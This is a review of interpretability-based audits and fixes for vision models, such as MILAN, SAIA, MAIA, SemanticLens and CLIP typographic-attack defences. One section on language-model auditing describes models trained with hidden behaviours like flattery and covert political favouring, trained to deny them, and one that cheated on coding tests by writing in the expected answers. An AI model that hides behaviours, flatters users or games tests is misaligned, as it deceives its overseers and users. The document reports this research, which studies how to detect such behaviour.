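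These findings do not show that blurring failed, because Yang and colleagues meant it to protect the people in a public dataset, not to stop networks from learning what a face looks like. They also warned that blurring does not guarantee privacy, since clothing or height can identify a person. Reversible blur is a more serious privacy problem than face neurons, but it is easy to fix by filling each face with its average colour instead. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that this lowered a ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by 0.49 points, compared with 0.87 for blurring.

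### Audits that test their own descriptions

Later audits of vision models address some of these weaknesses by experimenting on the model. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that describes what a whole model relies on to recognise something, rather than what a single neuron responds to. Two of MILAN's authors, Andreas and Torralba, were on the team.

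SAIA begins with experiments like MAIA's and then checks its conclusion. If it has concluded that a model recognises teddy bears by their educational settings, it generates images of teddy bears in classrooms and elsewhere, and compares the model's scores. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, it looks at the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds. In the teddy bear case, it found that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest.

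To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with 18 types of known dependencies. Each model combines an object detector with a component that lowers the score when some condition is missing. For example, a "bird" detector might give full scores only to birds on beaches. They compared SAIA with a MAIA-style agent, the best of ten such agents, and a "MILAN-style" method that describes only the images with the highest scores. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores on new images better than those of all three. However, this test closely resembles the check SAIA uses to improve its answers, which gives it an advantage. When GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the true dependencies, it preferred SAIA's only about 60 per cent of the time against each of the other methods, even for models with strong dependencies.

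The advantage was clearer on ten further models that each had two dependencies. When a model needed both conditions at once, SAIA found both in four of five cases, and the MAIA-style agent found both in none. When either condition was enough, SAIA found both in only one of five cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

SAIA also did worse on unusual demographic dependencies, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues suspected that built-in assumptions in SAIA's language model limit the explanations it considers. This is a serious weakness because audits are partly meant to find what nobody expected. On existing models, SAIA reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that the object detector YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The generated images supported these findings, but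 for these models there was no known answer to check them against.

### Audits of language models

Researchers have also planted hidden behaviours in language models to see whether auditors can find them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

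The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best extra tool. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, without the chat format. The tool therefore needed no access to the target's activations.

Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. They included sparse autoencoders, whose features come with written labels, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on models that had learned their behaviour from written documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They lowered it by almost 4 points on models with the stronger training.

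Sometimes the agent had a relevant description but didn't use it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder turned up a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

Anthropic has used written descriptions to audit its own models before release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data,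 in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The descriptions also contain many false details, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more, especially those that recur across neighbouring words.

The evidence that such tools help is weaker for behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and tested what caused them by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then asked an agent to predict whether particular edits would change a behaviour. Its predictions were no better with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders than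 when it only read the conversation.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to find because they often show up in the activations as concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually in the prompt, among many other things that the tools also describe. Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agent only to read activations, because otherwise it would have tested possible causes by editing the prompt. SAIA depends on such experiments.

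## Removing neurons that read misleading text

An image model that has learned to read can be fooled by a wrong label. OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP learned to read during training, and *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found that it used text to classify images. The Decoder reported that CLIP classifies an apple as an iPod if you stick a handwritten "iPod" note on it. OpenAI called these tricks typographic attacks and pointed out that they need only pen and paper.

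Written labels can be a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not cause it. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues created a small version of this problem, used MILAN's descriptions to find the neurons that respond to text, and switched those neurons off.

### A classifier that learned to read

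The experiment used ten ImageNet categories with 1,000 training photos each. Half of these photos had the correct category name written in the top-left corner. A new ResNet18 was trained on this set, with a tenth of the photos held back for validation. The test set had another 100 photos per category, each with a randomly chosen category name in the corner. If all ten names were equally likely, about 900 of the 1,000 test photos had the wrong name.

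The network classified 69.9 per cent of photos correctly without misleading text and 58.8 per cent with it. It had not learned to rely entirely on text, probably because half of its training photos had none.

MILAN then described 1,024 of the network's neurons. Hernandez and colleagues counted 300 as text neurons because their descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter". One of these, described as "words and letters", responded to the words "airline" and "truck". Hernandez and colleagues took the total as confirmation that the network used much of its capacity to read text. Unlike in the face audit, they mention no human check of the 300, so the true number of text neurons could be quite different. They also mention no count for the same network trained without labels.

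The researchers first ablated each text neuron on its own and measured how far accuracy fell on the validation photos. They then ablated the text neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had lowered accuracy least, and tracked accuracy on the misleading test photos.

Removing 13 text neurons raised accuracy from 58.8 to 63.7 per cent, closing 44 per cent of the gap. Using the same ranking on all 1,024 neurons, without the descriptions, raised accuracy by less than 1 point. So MILAN's descriptions helped identify neurons that were reducing accuracy.

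### Why 13?

However, Hernandez and colleagues chose to remove 13 neurons based on accuracy on the misleading test photos. Someone repairing a real model usually won't have such photos, or won't know how the text will mislead. Choosing the number that gave the highest accuracy also tends to exaggerate the gain, because some of it may be due to chance.

They acknowledged this and gave an alternative that uses only the validation photos and stops removing neurons at the last point before validation accuracy falls for good. That rule removes 8 neurons and raises accuracy on the misleading photos by 3.1 points, which is about 8 per cent of the errors and 28 per cent of the gap. This is the fairer estimate of what the method can do.

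The validation photos are poorly suited to choosing which neurons to remove, however, because about half of them, like the training photos, have the correct name in the corner. A neuron that helps the model use this text therefore improves validation accuracy. Ablating it lowers that accuracy, which puts it near the end of the removal order, and the stopping rule may prevent its removal altogether. As a result, the procedure tends to leave in place the neurons through which text has the most influence. Validation photos without text would have avoided this problem and been easy to get, since the researchers had added the text themselves.

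The ranking is also coarse. With 1,000 validation photos, each photo accounts for 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. And with 300 text neurons, the others can probably compensate for the loss of any one, in which case many would look equally unimportant.

These problems may partly explain why most of the harm remained (56 per cent of the gap with 13 neurons removed, and 72 per cent with 8). Some of the rest could come from neurons that carry information about text but whose MILAN descriptions don't mention it.

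The test was also easy. It used one artificial dataset, and the researchers knew the spurious feature in advance and could search for it with three common words. Cropping the corner off each photo would have removed the text. Hernandez and colleagues mention a harder case, in which a network associates cows with green grass. Deleting every grass neuron could harm the network's ability to recognise other things.

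The experiment also omits an obvious baseline, which is to show the network the same photo with and without text in the corner and pick the neurons whose activation changes most. This method requires no descriptions. The comparison with all 1,024 neurons shows that using MILAN's descriptions is better than ignoring what neurons respond to, but it doesn't show whether the descriptions are better than measuring those responses directly.

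### Dogs and their backgrounds

In 2024, Shaham and colleagues ran a similar exercise with MAIA, the agent that tests its guesses about neurons by experiment. They trained a ResNet-18 on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appears against its own kind of background, such as snow or jungle. The pairings change in the test pictures, so a network that has learned to recognise backgrounds does badly.

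The researchers trained a new, simple classifier on only some of the 512 neurons in the last layer, without ablating any. They first cut the 512 neurons to 50 with ℓ1 regularisation, a standard statistical method that pushes the weights of less useful neurons to zero. MAIA then examined each of the 50, often by generating images of all four breeds in different settings, and kept the 22 that seemed to respond to one breed whatever the background.

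The table compares this choice with others. "Balanced" means that the final classifier learned from pictures in which breed and background were unrelated.

| Neurons used | How they were chosen | Pictures for the final classifier | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original network | Unbalanced | 73.1 |
| 50 | Statistical method | Unbalanced | 77.9 |
| 22 | At random from the 50 | Unbalanced | 70.5 |
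| 22 | Statistical method | Unbalanced | 75.7 |
| 22 | MAIA | Unbalanced | 83.7 |
| 147 | Statistical method | Balanced | 83.0 |
| 22 | Statistical method | Balanced | 86.5 |

MAIA's choice of neurons beat the original network by 10.6 points. The statistical cut to 50 neurons, made before MAIA did anything, accounted for 4.8 of those points. The remaining 5.8 points are still a substantial gain, and the random choice shows that using fewer neurons doesn't explain it.

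However, the simple statistical method did better than MAIA when given only 320 balanced pictures. MAIA had no access to balanced data, as Shaham and colleagues stress, but it could generate its own pictures of any breed against any background. It used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Spawrious pictures came from version 1.4, so its test pictures probably looked a lot like the dataset, an advantage that would shrink with real photos.

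The task was also easier than open-ended description because the prompt explained what a spurious neuron was, and MAIA only had to sort neurons into spurious and reliable ones. The experiment didn't include MILAN, so it doesn't show whether MILAN's descriptions would have led to a worse choice.

### Rulers and plasters in skin photos

Spurious features matter more in medicine. Photos of harmless skin lesions often show a plaster, for example, so a model may learn that a plaster means the lesion is harmless.

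*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* tried to repair a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. SemanticLens feeds the images that most activate a neuron into a version of CLIP trained on skin photos, and compares the result with phrases such as "ruler" or "band-aid". The researchers labelled 40 of the 512 neurons in the model's second-to-last layer as responding to rulers, plasters or reddened skin, and removed them. As an alternative, they retrained the model on photos with such artefacts pasted on at random, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

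Both repairs improved accuracy on clean photos, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4 to 72.8 per cent. When the researchers added artefacts to the test photos, the retrained model was much less sensitive to them than the original, but the model with 40 neurons removed was almost as sensitive as before. A reddish tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20 per cent.

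Accuracy on ordinary data can be a misleading test of an edit. Removing neurons seemed to have worked when the model was tested on clean photos, and only tests on photos with added artefacts showed that it mostly hadn't. The neuron labels were still useful for the retraining, because the images that activated the labelled neurons helped the researchers find the photos with artefacts.

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand et al., 2025) gives two reasons why single neurons make poor targets for removal. Several neurons may represent the same thing, so removing some leaves others in place. A neuron may also respond to several things, including something the model needs, so removing it harms the model. A feature may not have its own neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise photos taken in San Francisco, but they never found a San Francisco neuron.

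Pahde and colleagues therefore prefer to look for a direction, a weighted combination of many neurons. They start with a few photos that contain the artefact and some that don't, and calculate which combination of activations distinguishes the two groups. They then score the other photos with it, ask a person to check the highest-scoring ones, and recalculate the direction with the corrected labels. This produces a more precise target and a list of affected photos. They used such directions to find and reduce spurious features in several kinds of network, including ResNet50 and vision transformers. The method needs examples of the artefact instead of a description, although a description could help somebody find the first examples.

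Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning, a 2025 method for language models, also works with directions. It removes unwanted directions from the activations while the model is learning a new task, so the model has to learn the task without them. MILAN's edit, by contrast, came after the network had learned to depend on text.

### Stopping CLIP from reading

The problem that inspired MILAN's text experiment now has better solutions, and the leading ones don't use written descriptions. Many versions of CLIP are transformers, whose attention heads each gather information from selected parts of the image. Some of that information goes into a summary that CLIP uses to classify the image.

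In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted text at the bottom of 10,000 photos and measured how much of each attention head's attention fell on it. Starting with the heads that attended most to the text, they removed a head's contribution to the summary if doing so improved accuracy on photos with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photos had fallen by a full percentage point. They removed the contributions of at most about a tenth of the heads.

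Hufe and colleagues also used misleading images to decide what to remove, as in the choice of 13 neurons, but they tested the result on different images, including photos of real objects with misleading text. On RTA-100, one of these test sets, accuracy rose by 11.9 to 16.6 points across five sizes of CLIP. Accuracy on ordinary test sets fell by about 1 point or less for all but one combination of test set and model. They also wrote misleading text on skin photos, which lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based melanoma detector by up to 22 per cent. The defence then raised it by up to 19.3 per cent.

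Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, used no misleading images to find the heads that read text. They split each head's output into features using a method related to the sparse autoencoder, and scored each feature by how similar its activating images were to one another. A feature for text gets a low score because its images have little in common apart from the text, whereas a feature for ducks activates on images that look alike. They suppressed every head whose average score was more than one standard deviation below the average for its layer. They fixed this cut-off in advance, so they didn't need examples of attacks to decide how many heads to suppress.

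They also tried a second score, which measures how strongly the parts of an image that contain text drive each feature. For this score, they did tune the cut-off, using a small set of images with misleading text. The table gives their results, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. The last three columns show results on sets of photos with misleading text. Defense-Prefix is an older method that leaves the image model unchanged and learns an extra word to add to CLIP's text input.

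| Defence | Ordinary photos (%) | RTA-100 (%) | Disentangling (%) | PAINT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, image similarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, effect of text | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 |

The lead over Dyslexify is less certain than it looks in the table. With more data, Hufe and colleagues reported 68.5, 70.7 and 72.2 per cent on the three sets, and the last is higher than either result from Liu and colleagues. Suppressing a head only when it is more active than it usually is on photos without text also reduces the damage to ordinary performance. On the largest CLIP model, this cut the biggest loss on ordinary photos from 2.9 points to 0.4.

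A model that can't read text can't be used to read road signs, and Hufe and colleagues recommend theirs only where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading. Their defence may also be less effective for chatbots that use CLIP to process images, because these often take in information about individual parts of the image as well as a summary of the whole image.

No experiment here compares written descriptions with measurements like these on the same network, so there is no good evidence that descriptions are a better way to choose what to remove. Measurement has an advantage for text because anyone can paste a word onto a photo and see which parts of the model react, although this works only if they already know what to paste.

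Labels can also help when you don't know what flaw to look for. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* compared the neurons that a ResNet50 uses to recognise oxen with a list of expected concepts, then inspected the important neurons that matched nothing on the list. These responded to palm trees, Indian people and watermarks. The researchers then generated pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of them.
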